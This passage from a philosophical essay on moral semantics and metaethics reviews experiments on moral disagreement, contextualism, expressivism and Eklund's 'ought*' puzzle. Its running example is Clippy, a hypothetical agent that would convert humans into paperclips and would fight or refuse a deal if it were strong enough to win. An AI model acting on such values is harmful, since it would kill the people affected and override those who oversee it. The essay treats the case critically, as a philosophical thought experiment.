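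Sarkissian and colleagues asked 88 students at Duke University about disputes between a classmate and a Mamilon. The students weren't relativists about everything. Their average agreement that one of the two must be wrong was 3.3 for moral disputes, such as whether a man may rob the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday, but 5.5 for disputes about where pasta comes from or whether Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter.

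Participants might have taken "wrong" to mean "unreasonable" rather than "untrue", so in a final experiment 90 students considered the two meanings separately. For the moral disputes, the average was 2.9 for the claim that at least one belief must be incorrect and 4.4 for the claim that at least one person must lack a good reason. For the disputes about pasta and Napoleon, the averages for the same two claims were 4.7 and 3.0. The students clearly distinguished truth from good reasons. But 4.7 is surprisingly low, since one side has to be incorrect about a question like whether Napoleon used a helicopter. A score near the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that people think both sides could be right.

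Contextualism and the fixed-reference view fit these results best, because both allow the classmate and the Pentar to speak truly. Relativists can say that participants were judging whether anyone had made a mistake in Kölbel's sense, which is to believe something untrue from the believer's own perspective. Shared-proposition theorists and those expressivists who say that Clippy's claim is false have to explain the results away.

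One possible explanation is that participants doubted whether the alien understood the act. Someone who doesn't know what a stabbing does to a human being may call it permissible without holding the opposite view from ours about what happened. Psychologists later changed the design to address participants' assumptions about the alien's understanding, and also varied its capacity to understand the harm. They then found high rates of objectivist answers. Clippy knows exactly what conversion does to people, so these later results may be a better guide to its case than the original ones.

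The early studies had problems with wording too. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley told participants that someone disagreed with them and offered several responses, including "It could be that you are mistaken, and the other person is correct." Pölzler and Wright, who reviewed the measures in this field, report that Goodwin and Darley counted this answer as subjectivist. But an astronomer can admit that a colleague may be right about the age of a star and still think there is only one correct answer. The 70 per cent of participants who said the other person must be mistaken about moral questions may therefore leave out some who believed in a single right answer but weren't sure they had it.

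### Disagreeing when nobody has to be incorrect

Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics* (2016), used the story about the knife to test whether people who think that neither speaker has to be incorrect also think that the speakers don't disagree. Jim overhears Sam say that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and answers, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." In the first experiment, 248 people recruited online rated either whether at least one judgement must be incorrect or whether it was appropriate for Jim to say "No". In the second, with 521 people, Khoo and Knobe dropped "No" from Jim's answer, and some participants rated the statement "In making the claims they do, Jim and Sam disagree."

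| Other speaker | Sarkissian and colleagues: one must be wrong | Khoo and Knobe, first experiment: one must be incorrect | First experiment: "No" is appropriate | Second experiment: one must be incorrect | Second experiment: they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same culture | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Other culture | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Alien | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

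People were much less inclined to say that someone must be incorrect when one of the speakers was an alien, but about as willing to say that the speakers disagreed. A third experiment, with 299 people, compared the alien's moral claim with an alien's claim that Napoleon used a helicopter. The ratings for "incorrect" and "No" were close for the Napoleon claim, at 5.2 and 5.6, but further apart for the moral claim, at 3.7 and 5.1.

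This helps contextualists with the problem of lost disagreement, because these participants don't seem to think that disagreement requires incompatible statements. Such a broad use of "disagree" would not be surprising. *It's common sense you don't need to believe to disagree* gives the example of Cato the Elder, who favoured an immediate campaign against Carthage when many senators wanted peace. We say that Cato and those senators disagreed, even if we think they differed only in what they favoured.

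The results are less decisive than the contrast in the table suggests. Each participant rated only one of the two statements, so we don't know how many would have said both that the speakers disagree and that neither must be incorrect. In the second experiment, the average rating for the alien was 4.2, which leans slightly towards saying that someone must be incorrect. "They disagree" also scored higher than "one must be incorrect" when both speakers came from the same culture, so some of the gap may not be due to one speaker being an alien.

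Khoo and Knobe also tested the reply "No" rather than "That's false". They point out that people can say "No" to a suggestion, which can't be false. For example, when one friend suggests getting a coffee, the other might answer, "No, let's get a beer." So we can't infer from their results whether people would find it equally appropriate for Ann to tell Clippy "That's false".

To show that disagreement of this kind is possible, Khoo and Knobe sketch a contextualist theory on which a conversation can leave open which norms the speakers are using. Suppose Ann's ranking and Clippy's are both still candidates. A moral sentence is true if it holds on every candidate ranking and false if it holds on none. With the original figures, "One shouldn't convert humans" holds only on Ann's ranking, so it is neither true nor false, and the same goes for Clippy's reply. When Ann speaks, she proposes to eliminate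 Clippy's ranking, and Clippy proposes to eliminate hers. They disagree because adopting both proposals would leave no ranking.

This theory explains how two people could disagree without either saying something false. But participants had to say either that one judgement must be incorrect or that both "could actually be correct". If neither judgement is true or false, neither is correct, so the theory doesn't quite match the answers it is meant to explain.

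### What competent speakers might not know

Khoo and Knobe argue that their results count against the view that "wrong" has the same content for every speaker. If the meaning of the word guaranteed that one of the two speakers was incorrect, people who know English should realise this. The argument doesn't require participants to be right about morality. If people who know no physics heard one speaker say "The speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second" and a speaker somewhere else deny that sentence, they might say that both could be right. They would be wrong about light, but their answer would still be evidence about the word "here".

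Some philosophers have started from these results. Suarez (2021), in *Theory-Indexed Moral Contextualism*, imagines aliens whose moral theory calls an act good if it accumulates enough nitrogen. Suppose a human says that it is wrong to kill for nitrogen and one of these aliens denies it. Suarez argues that both can clearly be right, because each claim depends on its speaker's moral theory. People from similar cultures are more likely to share a theory, which would explain why participants usually think that one of them must be wrong when they disagree.

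But the argument from competence is awkward for contextualists who rely on Finlay's explanation of "That's false". If competent speakers can overlook that "ought" depends on a standard, they could also overlook that "wrong" has the same content for everyone. A contextualist can answer that thinking about an alien makes the standard easier to notice, just as thinking about an Australian reminds us of hemispheres. That may be so, but we can't tell from the experiments alone whether participants have noticed something about the word or have just become less confident about morality.

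There is some evidence that people treat whether moral claims are universally true as a question to investigate. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, report experiments in which people used consensus about a moral claim as evidence that it was universally true. If they could tell from the meaning of "wrong" whether moral claims are universal, they wouldn't need to find out how many people agreed. Moss et al. (2025) describe research suggesting that the same person can treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative, and that social distance and perceived consensus affect the answers. It is more likely that people's theories about morality vary with the issue than that the meaning of "wrong" does, since it would be strange if the word changed its meaning every time an issue became controversial.

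Most speakers can also be wrong about their own language. Most people would probably deny that there is one proton in a helium nucleus, which has two, even if the sentence is literally true. A theory of meaning has to explain participants' responses to an imaginary case, but it doesn't have to make them true. Dowell's doubts about judging words in alien languages also apply, because the questionnaires attribute the English word "permissible" to a Pentar, which presupposes that this is what the Pentar means.

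### "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it"

Expressivism makes a more specific prediction, which experimenters can test without scenarios about aliens. It is odd to say "It's raining but I don't believe that it's raining", though it could be true. G. E. Moore made such sentences famous, and the usual explanation is that the first half expresses a belief that the speaker then denies having. Many expressivists think that moral sentences express attitudes the same way. If "Murder is wrong" expresses disapproval, then "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" should be equally odd, but Jack Woods argued in 2014 that it isn't.

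Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023), in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, asked English speakers whether sentences such as "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" made sense. In other sentences, the speaker denied thinking that the act was wrong. For comparison, they also tested versions about someone else, such as "Murder is wrong but Bill doesn't disapprove of it." The acts were murder, volunteering, eating meat and an unspecified "what she did", so that the answers wouldn't just depend on people's views about murder.

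Participants accepted the sentences about the speaker less often than those about someone else with both "think" and "disapprove", but the difference was smaller with "disapprove". In the first comparison between the two verbs, people accepted "I don't disapprove of it" about as often as they rejected it. Perhaps some of them took "Murder is wrong" as a report of what others call wrong, the inverted-commas use that Hare described. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén therefore tried "Murder is wrong, that's my opinion, but I don't disapprove of it." People accepted this less than half the time, and the gap between sentences about the speaker and those about someone else widened. Adding "under any circumstance" instead, to exclude exceptions, made no detectable difference to the gap.

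Calling something wrong is linked to disapproving of it, but this link seems weaker than the one between asserting something and believing it. The experiments may exaggerate the difference. The researchers excluded anyone who didn't respond strongly enough to the sentences with "think", which removed 32 of the 80 participants from the first comparison. The remaining participants were therefore bound to find the sentences with "think" odd, but they weren't selected for their responses to the sentences with "disapprove".

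Expressivists can accept a weaker link if they give up the claim that the two kinds of expression are exactly alike. The results are also roughly what we would expect on Björnsson and Finlay's contextualism, according to which Ann only conveys that she accepts a standard. But speakers can usually cancel what they merely convey without sounding odd, as in "He ate some of the cookies, in fact he ate all of them", so contextualists would have to explain why disapproval is harder to cancel. Disapproval doesn't seem to be part of the literal meaning of "wrong", because a sentence can naturally begin "If murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it".

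The experiments covered only "wrong" and disapproval. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén think "Murder is wrong, but I nevertheless plan to do it" sounds acceptable. This would count against a theory on which "wrong" expresses a plan not to do the act, but Gibbard can say that it expresses a plan to feel guilt or anger about the act.

Some shared-proposition theorists think that one can know what is right without caring about it. On their view, Clippy can coherently say, "Converting humans is wrong, that's my opinion, but I don't disapprove of it," and the sentence describes a very unusual speaker. The participants presumably imagined a human speaker, and they might have found such sentences easier to accept from an agent they knew cared only about paperclips.

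## What the choice of semantics changes when values conflict

Suppose philosophers and linguists have settled what moral "should" means. Clippy is about to start its machines. Ann tells it again that one shouldn't convert humans into paperclips, and Clippy answers that one should. The correct theory determines what Ann can say about that answer.

| If this is true | Is Clippy mistaken? | What Ann can claim beyond having her own values |
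|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | no | that her standard rules out conversion, which Clippy also believes |
| Fixed-reference view | no, it is talking about paperclips | that conversion is wrong, whatever Clippy's word stands for |
| Shared-proposition view | yes, on nearly every version | that Clippy has a false belief about a common subject |
| Truth relativism | yes as Ann assesses it, no as Clippy does | that Clippy's belief is false, though only by her standard |
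| Expressivism | Ann will say yes, and so express her plan | that Clippy is wrong, in the thin sense of "wrong" |

The choice of semantics hardly affects whether argument could change Clippy's values. Clippy knows every relevant fact and has finished reflecting, so nothing Ann could tell it would change them, even if the two are talking about the same subject and she is right about it. Kantians would disagree, but only because they think an agent like Clippy couldn't exist.

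### Whatever Ann says, Clippy can say back

In a post on his blog Hands and Cities, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks us to suppose that nothing independent of Ann and Clippy makes either of them right about what is valuable. We could still adopt a semantics in which Ann's word "good" refers rigidly to things like joy and love. She could then truly say that joy would be "good" even if she valued only paperclips. But Clippy's "good" would refer just as rigidly to paperclips, so Clippy could truly say that paperclips would be "good" even if it valued only joy.

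According to both truth relativists and expressivists, Ann and Clippy can each say that the other's claim is false.

Carlsmith imagines you and Clippy arriving at an empty planet. You want to fill it with happy people, and Clippy wants to fill it with paperclips. Neither of you will share or make a deal, so you fight. If his supposition is right, an impartial observer would see no more at stake than in a fight between Clippy and an agent that maximises staples. Carlsmith finds this hard to accept, as many people do.

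On the shared-proposition view, Clippy can still repeat everything Ann says, but at least one of them will be speaking falsely. But a shared subject is neither sufficient nor necessary for Ann to have an advantage over Clippy. Error theorists think the two share a subject and are both wrong about what one should do, so neither has an advantage. A realist could hold that Clippy's word is only about paperclips, but that reality somehow favours what Ann's word stands for. We therefore can't learn whether reality favours either of them by finding out what their words mean.

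### What a paperclip maximiser should do

Carlsmith also compares three views of how what you should do relates to what you would want if you understood everything. In his comparison, realists think that what you should do doesn't depend on what you value. Internalists think that full understanding always brings your values into line with what you should do.

| View | What should Clippy do? | What would Clippy want after ideal reflection? |
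|---|---|---|
| Externalist realism | whatever the true values require, such as helping people flourish | to make paperclips |
| Internalist realism | whatever the true values require | to do what the true values require |
| Internalist anti-realism | make paperclips | to make paperclips |

Externalist realists can say that Clippy is mistaken without claiming that it could ever see its mistake. But then Ann might also be mistaken and unable to see it. Carlsmith imagines a case in which we really should produce as much helium as possible. We might have an airtight proof of this, understand everything about helium, and still not care about it at all. Aliens who did care would be aghast that we wasted our time on love and games. Most realists would call helium a silly candidate, but that judgment relies on what humans care about.

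Internalist realism is the only one of the three views on which argument could change what Clippy cares about. On this view, if Clippy really understood why people matter, it would start to care about them. Carlsmith finds this the most appealing form of realism, but thinks it is very hard to explain how learning a fact could replace all of an agent's motives.

Internalist anti-realists seem to have to say that Clippy should make paperclips, even if that means killing someone called Bob. They can avoid this by choosing a semantics on which "Clippy shouldn't kill Bob" is true when we say it and "I should kill Bob" is true when Clippy says it. Carlsmith thinks this doesn't restore what realists hoped for, which was that Clippy would be wrong about its basic reasons.

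For his own life, though, he cares more about whether internalism is true than about whether realism is. If either form of internalism is true, Ann can be sure that if she fully understood what she should do, she would endorse it. If externalism is true, she might discover what she should do and never see the point of it.

### "But is it really better?"

Some readers of Yudkowsky felt that his theory left out whether it is really better to protect people than to make paperclips. He answers in *By Which It May Be Judged* that it is, because "better" stands for an ordering that puts life above paperclips. If someone still asks whether it is *really* better, Yudkowsky asks what would make the answer true. He expects it to be another ordering of actions or outcomes, probably one that also puts life first. The same applies to asking whether we are justified in keeping our own sense of what is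 better, since "justified" has truth-conditions too.

This is a good answer to some people. A nurse might learn that nothing in the laws of physics favors her patients' survival, and conclude that it is no better for them to live than to die. But she hasn't discovered anything about which is better, because the ordering that "better" stands for when she uses it still puts their survival first, and she was never using the word to talk about the laws of physics.

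But Clippy could reason in the same way. Yudkowsky suggests that an agent like Clippy would judge the outcomes it favours to be "moreclippy" rather than better. If it asked whether paperclips were really moreclippy than people, it would find that they were. Yudkowsky accepts this and says that Clippy is asking a different question from ours.

A shared-proposition theorist can also accept that the word "really" must have truth-conditions, and add that they are the same for every agent. So Yudkowsky's argument shows that Ann can't state her doubt without relying on some standard, but not whether Clippy must be asking a different question. Yudkowsky has answered Ann if she was worried that nothing matters, but if she hoped for something independent of her own standard that favours her over Clippy, he has only explained why, on his theory, she can't have it.

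### Two words for "ought"

Eklund builds a puzzle on a similar observation. He imagines a community whose word "ought*" has the same practical role as our "ought". Its members decide what to do by asking what they ought* to do, and they criticise people who do otherwise. But their word refers to a different property, so sometimes one ought to do one thing and ought* to do another.

The factory manager who resolved to do whatever "one should do", without deciding whose usage to follow, now has a harder problem. He knows he ought to let people go and ought* to convert them, and he wants to know which word to act on. If he asks which he ought to act on, the answer is "ought", and if he asks which he ought* to act on, the answer is "ought*". Both answers are true, but neither helps him choose. Asking which word he has more reason to follow doesn't help either, because the other community has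 reasons* as well.

In his review of Eklund's 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts*, McPherson explains the puzzle with a character called Bad Guy. We tell Bad Guy that he ought not to have done something, and he replies, correctly, that he did what he ought* to have done. For every criticism we make in our words, he can make a matching one of us in his. We may feel that there is a further question about which words get things right. If there is, we could have only true beliefs about what we ought to do, act on all of them, and still get something wrong that we have no way to describe.

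Perhaps one of the two words is metaphysically privileged, but Eklund asks what that would mean. If "privileged" means something like "the one we ought to use", the other community will say that their word is privileged*. If it describes a non-normative feature of the word, it is unclear why the manager should care about that feature.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, illustrates this with an example of Eklund's. Two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's word happens to pick out a more fundamental property, because all the food its members like contains a certain chemical element. Nobody would conclude that these people have better taste. Similarly, even if rightness were a reference magnet, which would help to explain how Ann and Clippy could be talking about the same thing, the manager would still have to decide what to do.

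Our inability to state the further question isn't a problem for everyone. Eklund says his own view may be that there are facts about what we ought to do and facts about what we ought* to do, and nothing further to ask. The puzzle troubles ardent realists, who think that reality itself favours some ways of acting. If practical role fixes reference, as Eklund thinks ardent realists need it to, "ought*" can't exist. McPherson suspects that the symmetry will also trouble many philosophers who aren't ardent realists. He also complains that Eklund spends only one paragraph rejecting an obvious reply, that only our words pick out genuinely normative properties.

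*Against Schmought (2021)* proposes a different solution. Having and applying certain normative concepts is supposed to commit people in ways that make it irrational to tolerate even the possibility of rival concepts. This would explain why Ann, unlike the manager, isn't tempted to treat "ought*" as an equally good guide. But the other community presumably has similar commitments to its own concepts, so each side would be rational to dismiss the other. *How to choose normative concepts* raises the related worry that there may be no starting point free of normative concepts from which we could convince everyone to adopt ours.

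Clarke-Doane thinks that the manager's problem isn't about language. We could suppose that everyone's "ought" refers to the same property, and the manager could still ask whether to be guided by that property or by the one we have been calling "ought*". A semanticist who knew everything about what words refer to couldn't settle this for him. (Clarke-Doane had pressed a similar challenge before, and Eklund regards it as in effect his own.)

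A decision would settle the question. The manager can know both that he ought to let people go and that he ought* to convert them, but he can't do both. Clarke-Doane counts this in favour of expressivists like Gibbard, who think the question of what one ought to do is, at bottom, the question of what to do. Eklund allows that this could explain why a question seems to remain once all the facts are known. But it doesn't help the ardent realist, because the manager could decide either way without missing any fact.

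### A human who would not converge

Clippy may seem too strange for ordinary judgements about right and wrong to apply to it. Sharon Street, an anti-realist, instead discusses an imaginary human, an "ideally coherent Caligula" who values torturing people. His values fit together perfectly, he isn't confused or misinformed, and he would keep those values however long he reflected. Yudkowsky presumes that other humans are asking the same moral question as we are, but that is false of Caligula by stipulation.

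Philosophical Disquisitions' *Objectivity and Truth* (2010) describes three views of Caligula. Kantians think he couldn't exist, because being an agent entails having certain values, such as respect for human dignity. Realists think he could exist but would be wrong to act on his values. Humeans, including Street, think he could exist and would have a reason to torture. On Street's account, something is a reason for you to act when your judgment that it is one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of your other judgments about reasons, as Caligula's would.

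Theories that agreed about Clippy also disagree about Caligula. If he says "Torture is right", then on Boyd's view he is probably saying something false, because he learned the word from people whose use of it is regulated by human goods. On Yudkowsky's view, he is saying something true about a different subject. Contextualists are split as well, because his claim is true by his own standard but false by the code of a community that forbids torture.

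Ronald Dworkin, a legal theorist, thought that torture is so plainly wrong, always and everywhere, that we should reject any theory on which Caligula has a reason to do it. Street answers that hardly any actual human being could meet the conditions for having such a reason. That is reassuring, but our condemnation of cruelty doesn't seem to depend on how rare such people are. Carlsmith remembers someone arguing that the Nazis acted wrongly because their own values, after full reflection, would not have endorsed what they did. Even if that is true, it is an odd reason for calling their actions wrong.

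Street also suggests that Caligula's reasons would seem less counterintuitive if we imagined him in vivid detail. Perhaps they would, though a good novelist can make us understand why a character does something without persuading us that he has any reason to. Her other replies are stronger. Caligula's reason to torture people doesn't give the rest of us one, and we can still condemn and stop him.

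She has her own challenge for realists. Natural selection shaped our moral beliefs by favouring whatever helped our ancestors survive and have children. As *A Normative Approach to Moral Realism* puts her argument, if this is enough to explain what we believe, any match between our beliefs and an independent moral truth would seem to be a coincidence. So if Ann tells Clippy that it is mistaken about a truth independent of them both, she needs to explain how she came to know that truth. She can't just point out that Clippy's beliefs follow its paperclip count, because Clippy could reply that hers follow what was useful to her ancestors.

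### "Stop"

Carlsmith's post on Hands and Cities is mainly about whether morality has authority. He imagines coming across a group of men beating a homeless man in an alley for fun. He would want to look them in the eye and say "Stop". He wouldn't be telling them what he preferred, advising them that they would regret it, or merely threatening them.

The number of socks in your drawer isn't up to you, but you can ignore it if you accept the consequences. The men in the alley aren't free to beat someone even if they accept the consequences. Carlsmith explains the difference using Hobbes's distinction between counsel and command. If someone is standing on your toe, you can inform him that the world would be better, by his own standards, if he moved (counsel), or you can tell him to get off (command), which you normally have the authority to do. But if Bob is foolishly refusing cancer treatment,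 you can be quite sure he is making a mistake and still have no authority to order him to accept it.

So Ann wouldn't automatically have authority over Clippy even if they were talking about the same thing and Clippy was wrong about it. Suppose the true moral theory tells everyone to produce as much pleasure as possible. Ann could then tell the men in the alley that they were failing to do this, but she would only be informing them. Carlsmith concludes that objective values may help explain moral authority but aren't enough on their own.

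He tentatively suggests that authority comes partly from norms that let agents with very different values live together. Agents who care about things as different as pleasure and paperclips have reason to commit to such norms, because otherwise they would waste so much fighting. On this view, when Ann says "Stop" to Clippy, she is treating it as a member of a community that these norms bind. If this works, someone who thinks that all values depend on the agent can still believe in moral authority.

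It works best when the agents need one another. If Clippy could easily defeat everyone, it would gain nothing from a rule against killing. Carlsmith suggests asking which norms agents would commit to if they didn't know what position they would occupy. But Clippy does know its position and may see no reason to ignore it. Carlsmith also admits that the suggestion doesn't fully capture what he feels about the men in the alley.

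### Persuading, bargaining and resisting

Ruth and Owen are both contextualists and agree that Clippy speaks truly when it says "One should convert humans". Ruth accepts Carlsmith's suggestion and thinks Clippy is violating norms that bind it. Owen thinks morality has no authority over Clippy, and that ordering it to stop is like giving orders to an avalanche.

They also disagree about what to do. Ruth wants to destroy the machines. Owen wants to offer Clippy an uninhabited planet full of iron if it leaves people alone. Each could change sides without changing their mind about authority, since Ruth might come to think a deal would save more lives, and Owen might come to think Clippy would break the deal.

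Whether a deal is worth making depends on things like strength and trust. Suppose Ann and Clippy each care only about how much of a planet they get, and a fight would ruin a fifth of it. If they are equally likely to win, fighting gets each 40 per cent on average (0.5 × 80), so both do better by taking half. If Clippy is 95 per cent likely to win, it can expect 76 per cent from fighting and will refuse an equal split. These figures don't depend on whether Clippy's "should" means the same as Ann's.

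How to treat someone whose values differ from ours is a moral question, so human values bear on it. Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding and friendly group of people who mainly want to use what they own to make paperclips. Most of us would leave them alone, as we do stamp collectors, even if we thought the steel could be put to better use. We would resist them if they broke into our homes to turn us into paperclips, but we would be responding to the attack, since their values differ from ours in both cases.
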